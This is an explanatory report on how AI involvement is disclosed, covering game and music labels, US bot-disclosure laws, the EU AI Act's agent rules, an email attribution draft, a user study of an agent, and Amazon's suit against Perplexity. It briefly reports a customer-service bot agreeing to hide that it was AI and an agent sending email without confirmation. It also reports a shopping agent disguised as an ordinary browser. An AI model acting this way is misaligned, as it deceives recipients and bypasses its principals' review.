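Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, shows its disclosures to customers. Since January 2024 its owner, Valve, has asked developers about both "pre-generated" content, which is made with AI tools during development, and "live-generated" content, which AI makes while someone is playing. In January 2026 Valve clarified that it was asking about content that reaches players, such as artwork, sound and story, and not about tools that only make development more efficient.

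Valve's two categories separate situations with different consequences, since a developer can inspect a picture before selling the game but not a line of dialogue that doesn't exist yet. The same difference applies to agents. Ana can read a draft before it goes out, but she can't read in advance what her agent will answer next month. The categories don't form a scale, and a game can belong to both. On the store page, the developer's own description helps customers more than the category names would, but some descriptions are more detailed than others.

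Music companies are moving towards credits for each part of a recording. In September 2025 Spotify announced support for an industry standard from DDEX, a music-data organisation, that lets credits state whether AI was used for the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. Listeners already know these as separate jobs, and the credits can describe a song with a human singer and AI drums without classifying the whole song as "assisted" or "generated". Artists and labels choose what to submit, so a missing credit is weak evidence that no AI was involved.

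Software projects come closest to separating who did the work from who is responsible for it. The rules for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, provide an "Assisted-by" tag for naming the AI tool and model. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. A human must review the code, add that line and take responsibility for the contribution.

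The first tag on such a patch shows a maintainer that AI helped, and the second shows who is responsible for the result. "Assisted-by" doesn't show whether the tool wrote one line or all of them, but that matters less when a named person is responsible for every line. But unlike a landlord, kernel developers know the convention, can read the code, and can turn away contributors who abuse their trust.

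### Organic food: tiers with a measurable boundary

American rules on organic food are an example of precisely defined tiers. A product may be called "100 percent organic" if all its ingredients are organic, "organic" if at least 95% are, and "made with organic" followed by the names of ingredients if at least 70% are. These shares are measured by weight or volume, excluding water and salt. Below 70%, a company may mention organic ingredients only in the ingredients list.

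Sorting products into the tiers is mostly arithmetic, and independent certifiers check it, so the scheme does well on the first test. Telling the tiers apart is harder for readers. The plain word "organic" belongs to the middle tier, but readers can't infer the 95% threshold from the word. Products in both of the upper tiers may carry the same government seal, so a shopper who looks only at the seal can't tell them apart. The FTC had turned down a similar two-level scheme for "Made in USA" claims.

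Batte and colleagues found in a 2007 *Food Policy* study that shoppers in Ohio would pay more for partly organic food than for conventional food. This suggests that lower tiers can be worth having, but it doesn't show that shoppers know which percentage each phrase stands for. The FTC's 1995 attitude survey has the same weakness, because people in it accepted a label after learning the facts behind it.

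A shopper can understand "made with organic oats" without knowing the 70% rule, because the label names the ingredient. A notice such as "AI wrote the summary" would work the same way.

### "Autopilot" and the names of driver assistance

The engineering organisation SAE International divides driving automation into six well-known, clearly defined levels, from 0, where the driver does all the driving, to 5, where the vehicle can drive itself anywhere. At Level 2 the car controls steering and speed at the same time, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Engineers can sort systems by who must watch the road, but drivers mostly see the names carmakers choose.

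In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers on five Level 2 systems: Tesla's Autopilot, Audi's and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Participants saw the names but not the makers, and said which behaviours they thought would be safe while the system was on.

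| Behaviour that participants considered safe | Autopilot | The other four |
|---|---|---|
| Taking their hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% or less |
| Taking a nap | 6% | About 3% |

All five systems belonged to the same level, so the names alone gave people different ideas of what the car could do. Fewer people thought they could let go of the wheel with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, even though Super Cruise was designed for hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways, with a camera checking that the driver was watching the road.

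The survey doesn't completely isolate the effect of the word "autopilot". Tesla's system was famous, and some participants must have recognised it and recalled videos or news reports, so their answers would reflect its reputation as well as its name. This offers little reassurance to anyone choosing a label for AI involvement, because that label will acquire a reputation too.

These figures are the most relevant to agents because they concern what people think a machine will do without them, rather than how a text was produced. A driver who misjudges Autopilot may look away from the road, which is more dangerous than trusting an article a little too much after misjudging AI's share of it. Even the 3% who thought a nap was safe with the other systems would be a serious problem if they acted on that belief, so a low average rate of misunderstanding may still be too high.

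In December 2025, California's motor-vehicle regulator adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot had been misleading, and by February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the term in its marketing there. The car's manual and warnings told drivers to stay attentive, but the name suggested otherwise. A company that calls its product an "autonomous agent" while telling customers to check everything it does would give them a similarly mixed message.

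## What do American bot-disclosure laws require, and would people understand the notice?

Under the FTC's deception test, a business must judge case by case whether failing to disclose a machine would mislead people. Several states have added a fixed duty to disclose. These bot-disclosure laws cover conversations, sales and decisions, so they fit Ana's emails more closely than the labelling rules for pictures and articles do. But nearly all of them assume that a business is using the machine to deal with a customer.

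### What triggers the duty

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, depends on the sender's intentions. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is illegal to communicate with someone in California online through a bot if the person using it

1. intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity,
2. does so in order to deceive them about the content of the message, and
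3. wants to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

Anyone who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under the law. The law firm Proskauer reads the law as excluding most customer service. A bot that answers a question about an old order is probably not covered, but it might be if it suggests a matching outfit.

Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the state's code, a business dealing with consumers must disclose its use of generative AI if a customer makes a "clear and unambiguous" request. Licensed professionals, such as nurses, must disclose it without being asked when the interaction is high-risk, for example when the AI collects health data or gives medical advice. The legislature passed the original law in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. Its 2026 amendments changed definitions and a section on liability but not the duty to disclose.

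The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), in force since September 2025, prohibits using a chatbot in trade with consumers in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, uses a similar test to decide when notice is required. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the California law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test.

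Maine's rule depends on what a reasonable person would believe, which can change. As long as people presume that a human wrote any unlabelled email, the rule covers most emails that a company's AI sends to consumers. If people come to expect AI to write such emails, the rule will cover fewer of them even if the legislature never amends it, and companies will have an interest in arguing that this shift has already happened. The FTC faced a similar question when it decided that buyers no longer assumed unmarked goods were American.

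New York's law on AI companions requires a notice even when users already know they are talking to an AI. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1702* (2025), operators must notify users at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), Assembly member Alex Bores explains that people can know they are talking to an AI and still start treating it as human. The reminder is meant to interrupt this. Another New York bill from 2025 would have required companies to add that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted law requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human.

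| Law | Trigger | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots (2019) | Intent to mislead, as described above | Anyone using the bot | It is a bot | None specified |
| Utah (2024, amended 2025 and 2026) | A clear question, or a high-risk professional service | Businesses dealing with consumers; licensed professionals | The person is interacting with generative AI | Up to $2,500 per violation |
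| Maine (2025) | A reasonable consumer could think it is human | Anyone using a chatbot in trade with consumers | The consumer isn't dealing with a human | Up to $1,000, according to CompliancePoint |
| California, companions (2025) | A reasonable person would think it is human | The chatbot's operator | It is "artificially generated and not human" | Injured users can sue for damages |
| New York, companions (2025) | Any conversation with an AI companion | The companion's operator | The user isn't communicating with a human | Up to $15,000 a day |
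| Colorado (from January 2027) | An automated system materially influences an important decision about someone | The business using the system | It uses such a system and, after an adverse decision, what role the system played | Up to $20,000 per violation |

The Maine figure comes from *Maine’s New AI Transparency Law*, a summary by the compliance firm CompliancePoint. The New York penalty comes from Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, and the Colorado penalty comes from ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

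AB 410, a much broader California bill from 2025, would have required bots that could pass for human, whatever their purpose, to disclose that they were bots when they first communicated with someone and to answer truthfully if asked. The Assembly passed it, but it stalled in a Senate committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### Colorado gave up a general notice

Colorado's 2024 AI Act also contained a general disclosure duty. Businesses offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers would have had to make sure, from 30 June 2026, that each consumer was told about the system (Colorado General Assembly, *Disclosure of an artificial intelligence system to consumer*, 2026). The duty never took effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

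The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about people's access to things like jobs, loans, health care and housing. It requires a notice to consumers whether or not they interact with the automated system, although a summary by the legislature's staff, Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a notice for consumers who "interact with" one. For example, an applicant for a flat is entitled to the notice even if they never interact with the software that ranks applicants.

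Under the law, an AI output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Spell-checking doesn't count, and neither does using a tool solely to draft or summarise material for human review.

After an adverse decision, the business has 30 days to describe in plain language the role the system played. The consumer can then ask for "meaningful human review" where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. Clicking "approve" without reading would not meet this standard or the European one for editorial review.

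Two weeks later Polis signed a separate act for chatbots open to the public. Starting in January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) requires their operators to tell users that the service is AI.

### Do these laws reach Ana's agent?

Probably none of these laws requires a notice when Ana's agent writes to her landlord about the heating. Utah's duty falls on businesses and professionals, and Ana is neither. Maine's law requires notice to consumers, but in this relationship the consumer is Ana. The companion laws and Colorado's chatbot act protect the user of a service, so Ana's app might have to remind her that it is AI, which she already knows, but it would not have to tell her landlord.

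California's 2019 law comes closest to covering Ana. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*, a "person" can be an individual, a company or a government body, so Ana could break the law by deceiving a company through her agent. But she would have to mislead the recipient about the message's content as well as about the bot. If her agent signs as Ana and accurately reports that the radiators are cold, she hasn't broken the law. Even in the lease renewal, she wouldn't break it by hiding the agent if her offer was honest.

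The California law also fits agents badly because it classifies whole accounts rather than individual messages. It defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions aren't the result of a person. When the law was new, ABTL (2019), a trial lawyers' association, noted that both this phrase and "the result of a person" were still undefined. Suppose Ana's agent sends a message from an email account where she writes half the messages herself. The account probably isn't a bot, so the law wouldn't cover the message. If the agent sent the same message from its own address, that account could be a bot.

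Private sales are a harder case. Suppose Ana's agent sells her old sofa to a neighbour without revealing that it is an agent. California's law would apply only if the agent also deceived the neighbour about the sofa, say by claiming it was new. Maine's might require a notice even if every statement about the sofa was true, because the law applies to any "person" and the neighbour is a consumer. Verrill's *Maine Law Now Requires Limited Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a law firm's note, interprets the duty as applying to individuals as well as businesses. However, a single sale between neighbours may not count as trade. Neither law applies if the agent only asks the neighbour to turn the music down, because no sale is involved.

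If a letting company's AI agent answers tenants under the name "Sam", Maine's law would probably require a notice. In Utah, assuming the tenancy counts as a consumer transaction, the company could wait for a tenant to ask. A tenant who writes "Is this really Sam?" may not have asked clearly enough, and most people who assume Sam is human won't ask at all. In Colorado, the company will have to notify applicants if software materially influences who gets a flat. Ana could therefore be entitled to know about her landlord's AI without having to disclose her own.

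### What the notice leaves out

Even where a notice is compulsory, it covers little of what a recipient needs to know. Applied to the five points on which a recipient's beliefs should match the facts, the laws do the following:

| What the recipient needs to know | What the laws provide |
|---|---|
| Whether a human or a machine is on the other end | The bot, chatbot and companion laws all cover this |
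| Whom it acts for | None of the notices has to include this |
| Who chose the wording or terms | Colorado's explanation of the system's role may cover it, but only after an adverse decision |
| Whether a human approved this step | Colorado's explanation may cover it, and a consumer can ask for a human review afterwards |
| Who answers for it | None of the notices has to include this |

A customer who opens a chat window on a bank's website knows from the setting that the bot acts for the bank, even if the notice doesn't say so. The landlord can't tell from an unfamiliar email address whom the bot acts for.

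Utah has a good rule that a business can't defend itself against the state's consumer protection laws by arguing that generative AI made the statement. But nobody has to tell customers about this rule. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some jurors assigned part of the fault to the AI itself, which suggests that some customers won't guess the rule.

The wording can also mislead when someone copies it from a companion app to a personal agent. If Ana reads and sends an email that AI drafted, a notice that the landlord "isn't communicating with a human" would be false. If her agent replies under a standing instruction, the notice is defensible, but the landlord could conclude that nobody will read the answer or that the request didn't come from a real tenant. New York wrote the sentence for companion apps, whose characters don't represent anyone the way Ana's agent represents her.

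Utah's safe harbour protects businesses that disclose, at the start and throughout the interaction, that the system is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant. Any of the three statements qualifies, but readers may interpret them differently. "I am not human" rules out a person on the other end, while "AI assistant" may suggest that the AI is helping a person. Rae's respondents also disagreed about how much "AI assistance" covers. Utah's consumer protection agency can write rules on which forms of disclosure qualify, so it could test the three phrases before approving them.

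### AI phone calls

Older rules on automated phone calls go further than the bot laws. When a business in California uses an automatic dialling and announcing device, a live person must first explain what the call is about, identify the organisation behind it and give its contact details, then ask whether the listener agrees to hear the recording, according to *AB 410*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill. If the recording has an artificial voice, the caller must disclose that too.

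In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent before using one. The rule suits a recorded advertisement better than an AI agent that holds a conversation.

That August the FCC proposed a disclosure rule specifically for AI calls. Callers would have to mention AI when asking for consent and disclose it again at the start of each call. A year later the agency hadn't adopted the rule. The proposal included an exemption from the robocall restrictions for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to speak on the phone. A notice that discloses only whether a call uses an AI-generated voice wouldn't distinguish someone who types every word and has a machine read it aloud from an AI sales agent that makes up its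 own replies.

### Compliance, enforcement and noticing

None of these laws has yet led to a well-known case, partly because of how California's law is designed. A prosecutor would have to prove what the bot's user intended, and the law specifies no penalty. It also gives deceived people no right to sue, although according to Mondaq they might try a claim under the state's unfair competition law. AB 410 would have dropped the intent requirement, let the attorney general and local prosecutors bring cases, and set a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

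Evidence on compliance is mostly anecdotal. The committee's analysis describes a 2024 *Wired* test of a customer service bot from Bland AI. In a mock call for a dermatology office, the bot agreed to hide from the patient that it was an AI. The analysis also reports that Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama disclosed that they were AI before use, while ChatGPT showed only a standing reminder that it could make mistakes. The committee thought that a disclosure at the start of a chat is easy to program, but that it is harder to ensure a model never claims to be human under pressure. Laws that rely on the customer to ask, such as Utah's, depend on the model not making that claim.

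The evidence on whether people notice and understand such a disclosure is better, but it comes from experiments on written content. Most participants believed the labels they read, but some misidentified the author moments later, and many apparently overlooked the label. A line at the foot of an email will probably be less effective than a sentence on a screen that participants are paid to read.

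No participants in these experiments saw the statutory wording in a live conversation. A copy test could show tenants a chat with "Sam" under each state's notice and ask what Sam is, whether a manager will see the complaint, and whether the company must keep a promise Sam makes. The answers would show whether the notice misleads people on points it doesn't mention. For example, tenants might know that Sam is a machine but wrongly believe that no manager will see the complaint and that the company doesn't have to keep Sam's promise.

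### The federal push against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. Among other steps, it told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The department's list had to include laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

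The argument about truthful outputs is unlikely to be used against bot notices, because "I am an AI" is a truthful output. The notices are more vulnerable to the free speech argument. ZwillGen notes that the order explicitly exempts child safety from the effort to override state laws, which may help the companion laws to the extent that they protect minors.

The FTC had to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. It did so in a July 2026 proposal on hidden aims in AI systems, and the comment period closed on 31 July, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The proposal offers disclosure as a remedy. The law firm Steptoe reads it as letting a company satisfy both federal and state law with a clear, persistent and prominent notice that its system puts state requirements ahead of accuracy. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026), by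 a lawyer at TechFreedom, argues that the agency has limited power to override state laws in any case.

The order also told the FCC to start a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, told Congress that the agency would do so and was "open-minded" about the outcome, FedScoop reports. The FCC had already raised the idea of overriding state AI laws in a September 2025 inquiry about telephone and internet networks. California's attorney general and 23 others opposed it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and two other groups argued that Congress had never given the FCC this power (EPIC, 2026).

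In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those on AI development. Bot-disclosure laws mainly govern how people use a finished system, so they might survive, depending on the bill's final wording.

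The dispute was still going on in late November, and EPIC had contested every federal move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States have kept legislating despite the order. Colorado passed both of its 2026 laws after the order was issued, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the one on automated decisions. Utah passed four more AI laws in its 2026 session, according to ungovr, a site that tracks legislation, but a companion-chatbot bill that had passed the House 68 to 1 failed in the Senate.

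### The case for a plain yes/no notice

A notice that states only "this is an AI" has advantages. Senders can't choose the milder of "assisted" and "generated", because the notice uses neither word. An agent's provider can add the notice to every message automatically. Regulators can check a company's chatbot by opening a chat, whereas checking a claim about human review means investigating what happened inside the company.

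The notice also corrects the most basic mistake, since people tend to assume a human wrote the message. A landlord who learns that an agent wrote an email can ask whether Ana has seen it. Without the notice, most landlords wouldn't think to ask.

California's committee acknowledged that criminals would ignore a disclosure rule, but argued that notices from everyone else would teach people, particularly older ones, how common bots are. That seems plausible, although the implied authenticity effect could make an undisclosed bot more convincing. The effect was small for labelled pictures, and nobody knows how large it would be for phone calls or chats.

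### The case against it

The same notice can describe very different levels of AI involvement. "This message comes from an AI agent" would be true whether Ana had dictated every term and her agent had only chosen the wording, or the agent had accepted a repair clause she never saw. Landlords who think less of AI messages would penalise both equally, so Ana would gain nothing from having been careful.

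A yes/no notice also needs a threshold, because the law still has to define who must give it. After objections to AB 410, its author agreed to exempt bots with "some form of human oversight". A letting company could then employ one person to tap "approve" on a thousand replies a day and argue that it owed tenants no notice. The committee compared this with an existing California exemption for AI-written messages to patients, but that exemption would be much harder to abuse because it requires a licensed or certified health care provider to have read or reviewed the message.

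Companies may also give the notice too often, because California and Utah protect anyone who discloses and their bot laws don't penalise an unnecessary notice. Suppose AI handles 600 of a letting company's 1,000 emails, and the company puts "AI may be used in our correspondence" on all of them. Even a tenant who knew these figures could conclude only that any one email had a 60% chance of being handled by AI. The company is better protected, but tenants still can't tell which emails came from a person.

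Some opponents object to mandatory disclosure itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a duty covering harmless as well as deceptive chatbots would violate the First Amendment. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, worried that it would threaten anonymous speech, since whistleblowers may come to rely on bots. The committee answered that courts generally treat disclosure rules more leniently than limits on what people may say, and that what a bot says on its own is further removed from human expression. It accepted that its reasoning is less certain when someone has carefully shaped the bot's message.

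That exception matters more for Ana than for a bank. If she dictates a complaint and her agent tidies and sends it, the complaint is largely her own speech, and a compulsory label would encourage the landlord to discount it. If the agent is negotiating for her without supervision, the landlord has a much stronger claim to know. Applying the same rule to both emails would be simple, but it would put the greater burden on Ana's speech in the dictated complaint, where the landlord has less need of the notice.

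## Does it help to say whom the agent acts for?

No American bot law requires a notice to include whom the bot works for, so a landlord who gets an AI message from an unfamiliar address may still have to guess. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission interprets this to mean that an agent must also name the person or organisation it acts for (its principal). Most of the evidence on naming the principal concerns actions rather than labelled content, but it comes from legal guidance, a technical proposal and a lawsuit. The one study that used a working agent observed principals, not recipients.

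### The duty to name the principal

In guidelines published on 20 July 2026, the European Commission wrote that agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". It reasoned that recipients should know where a message comes from, and who delegated the authority and is accountable for the consequences. Its examples of agents' tasks include making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating or concluding contracts and buying things.

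Agents must also tell the principal that they are AI at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, and at every new interaction. This includes cases where the agent relies on another AI system's output, as Ana's would if the landlord had an agent too. But a list of what the agent has agreed to would be more useful to Ana than a reminder that it is an AI, and the Commission doesn't ask for such a list.

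The Act places no duty on Ana, because she uses her app in a purely personal capacity. The app's provider has to build in the notice even if all its customers are private individuals, so Ana gains nothing by switching to a rival app that is on the European market and follows the same rule.

Providers often can't predict whom a general-purpose agent will deal with. In that case, they have to design it to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including someone who represents a company.

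The legal basis for naming the principal is weaker than for disclosing the AI. Article 50(1) mentions only the AI system, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions were ready. The Commission's page for them, last updated on 5 November, offers 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

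A provider that discloses the AI but not the principal could therefore argue that it has complied with the Act. If it hides the AI as well, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or, for small companies, whichever is lower. Anyone affected, including the landlord, has the right to complain to the national authority.

### What counts as a notice

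People must get the notice by the time they first interact with the system. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice is usually enough, and gives the example of an AI label at the top of an agent's email. It expects reminders in riskier situations, such as financial advice and complaints handling.

An agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about this. If the landlord writes to Ana's agent, "I'm sorry, I know it's been a hard winter for you", the agent probably has to repeat that it is an AI.

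The Commission considers several kinds of disclosure insufficient on their own:

- a clause in the terms and conditions
- metadata or a watermark that the person can't perceive
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like persona that could mislead
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a purely technical description, such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models).

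A letting company couldn't meet this standard by printing "AI may be used in our correspondence" on every email, or by signing an agent's replies "Sam" with no other disclosure. "Assistant" is acceptable if the notice also mentions AI, since the Commission suggests "This is an AI-powered assistant" for phone calls. Even then, Rae's results on "AI assistance" are a reason for caution.

The Commission's sample wordings include "You are interacting with an AI system", which many chatbots already display in some form. None of the samples names a principal, so providers have no model for the new part of the rule.

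No notice is necessary when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", such as a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers. It also points out that people who know chatbots and agents exist don't necessarily recognise one when they encounter it, which is consistent with what Zhu and Molnar found about frequent AI users.

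### Where Ana's five cases fall

The duty to give notice covers only direct interaction with an AI. If a customer service employee uses an AI tool to help write replies, the customer is interacting with the employee and needs no notice. If a service mixes human and AI replies, the AI replies need a notice unless a human who is the customer's main contact has "properly reviewed" and sent them. It isn't enough that a human could step in.

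The Commission doesn't discuss a case quite like Ana's, but its reasoning gives fairly clear answers:

| Case | Does the landlord have to get a notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI corrects spelling | No | Ana writes to the landlord herself |
| 2. AI drafts, Ana reads and sends | No | Ana has reviewed the email and is the correspondent |
| 3. Ana taps "approve" unread | Probably | A tap without reading isn't a proper review |
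| 4. Standing instruction | Yes | The agent manages the correspondence |
| 5. Agent negotiates and accepts | Yes | The agent negotiates and concludes a contract |

This puts the unread tap on the same side as the standing instruction, whereas a rule based on approval alone would have separated them.

However, the provider has to apply the rule, and it can't see whether Ana has read a draft. Her app could put a notice on every email it drafts, including those she has read and corrected. Or it could leave the notice off if she kept the draft open for, say, ten seconds. Providers whose customers dislike the notice will be tempted to treat every tap as a review. The Commission defines review strictly for published articles but doesn't define it for messages.

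Even if every provider follows the rule, some things stay hidden from the landlord. In case 2, AI wrote every word, but the landlord gets no notice. In case 5, the landlord learns that an AI negotiated for Ana, but not that she never saw the repair clause. The agent also mentions the night shifts of Ana's flatmate. The flatmate isn't interacting with the agent and so gets no notice under Article 50(1), but may have other rights under data protection law.

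If the landlord's agent negotiates for the other side and no person is meant to see the messages between the two agents, those messages need no notice. Once either human reads them, this exclusion is hard to rely on.

### How an email could carry the name

An email's header is a set of fields, such as "From" and "Subject". Mail programs display a few of these fields and hide the rest. In *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, Chuang and Gustafsson (2026), both engineers at Google, propose two new fields for messages that agents send. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that develops internet standards. It is dated 19 June and expires on 21 December unless a newer version replaces it.

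| Field | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| "Agent-of" | The email address of each human responsible for the agent | People and software |
| "Agent-attribution" | Encoded data that can describe more complicated chains of responsibility and delegation | Software only |

Either field identifies the message as an agent's. If Ana's agent starts a second agent to find a plumber, the second should carry her address too. That way, a recipient who gets unwanted email from an agent can write to a human and ask them to stop it.

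Ana's landlord would see "Agent-of: ana@example.com" only if the landlord's mail program displayed the field, which the draft doesn't require. A hidden field would be like the metadata that the Commission doesn't accept as a notice on its own. Software could still use it, for example to move agents' messages into a separate folder. The second field would look to the landlord like a meaningless string of letters and numbers, and the draft doesn't yet define what details it may contain.

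The human responsible for an agent isn't always its principal, the party it acts for. If a property manager sets up an agent that writes to tenants for the landlord, the disclosure's field for the responsible human might give the manager's address. A tenant could then find someone to complain to without learning whom the agent acts for.

The draft has some protection against false names:

1. The domain that sends the email, such as example.com, should add a digital signature covering the new fields.
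2. The recipient's mail system must verify that signature before using the fields.
3. It must also check that the responsible person's address belongs to the same domain as the signature, or to a closely related one.

A fraudster sending from another domain therefore couldn't pass the check with Ana's address. Ana's own app couldn't either if it sent from its own domain and gave her usual address elsewhere. It would have to send through her email provider. If that provider has millions of customers, the signature shows only that the message came through its system, so the provider has to stop one customer from naming another. A fraudster can also register a new domain and invent a responsible person there. Chuang and Gustafsson acknowledge that the information is "simply a claim by the sender".

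### What principals object to

A notice that names Ana suggests that she stands behind the message. How far that is true depends on how she feels about what her agent does. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student used it for five tasks, with made-up documents and a test email account, and rated the agent after each one on scales from one to five:

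| Task | Success | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the only task for which most students strongly wanted the agent to ask first. All 20 complained that it had sent the message without a preview or confirmation, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for users' regret about an action the agent took without their authorisation, even when it was done well.

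However, the students' task had told them to have the agent send an email. One admitted this but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. These students had authorised the email in the ordinary sense, but still thought the agent should have checked with them first. Similarly, with the schedule, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

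Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others. That is plausible, but the email task was also the only one in which the agent contacted another person. In the assignment task, it only checked files and submitted nothing. The researchers accept that their design can't separate these causes. The study shows that students wanted a confirmation step, but it didn't test an agent that asked first, so we don't know whether they would have used the step carefully. The sample was small, and none of the students had used a comparable agent before.

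The Commission's rule that agents disclose themselves to their principals wouldn't have helped these students much. They already knew they were using an AI, but they had no chance to see the email before the agent sent it. The rule applies "at the point of authorisation" but doesn't require an agent to ask for authorisation before it sends something.

### Shops that want agents to identify themselves

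Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns disclosure to a website rather than a person. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent that can shop for the user. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. According to the Ninth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to use a string that would reveal when the agent was active.

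Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of pages that require a login (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). In October 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser (Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction*). Amazon sued the following month, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025)).

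If Ana used Comet to order from Amazon, Amazon would know whose account was placing the order, but it says it couldn't tell whether she or an agent was clicking. A landlord who gets an email marked only "sent by an AI agent" knows that an agent is involved but not whom it represents. Amazon and the landlord each need to know both whether an agent is acting and whom it acts for.

Perplexity had a strong reason not to identify its agent, because Amazon could then have blocked it. People who disclose AI in a message risk being judged less favorably or getting a lower offer, but an agent that identifies itself to a shop may be refused access.

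In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon's store, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and that the agent is "a tool, not a person". It therefore concluded, on the facts before it, that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the agent's help. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex (2026)). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

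The decision made the Ninth Circuit the first federal appeals court to rule on how federal law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But it concerned a preliminary ban under hacking laws, so it didn't decide whether an agent has to identify itself.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse can't see passwords.

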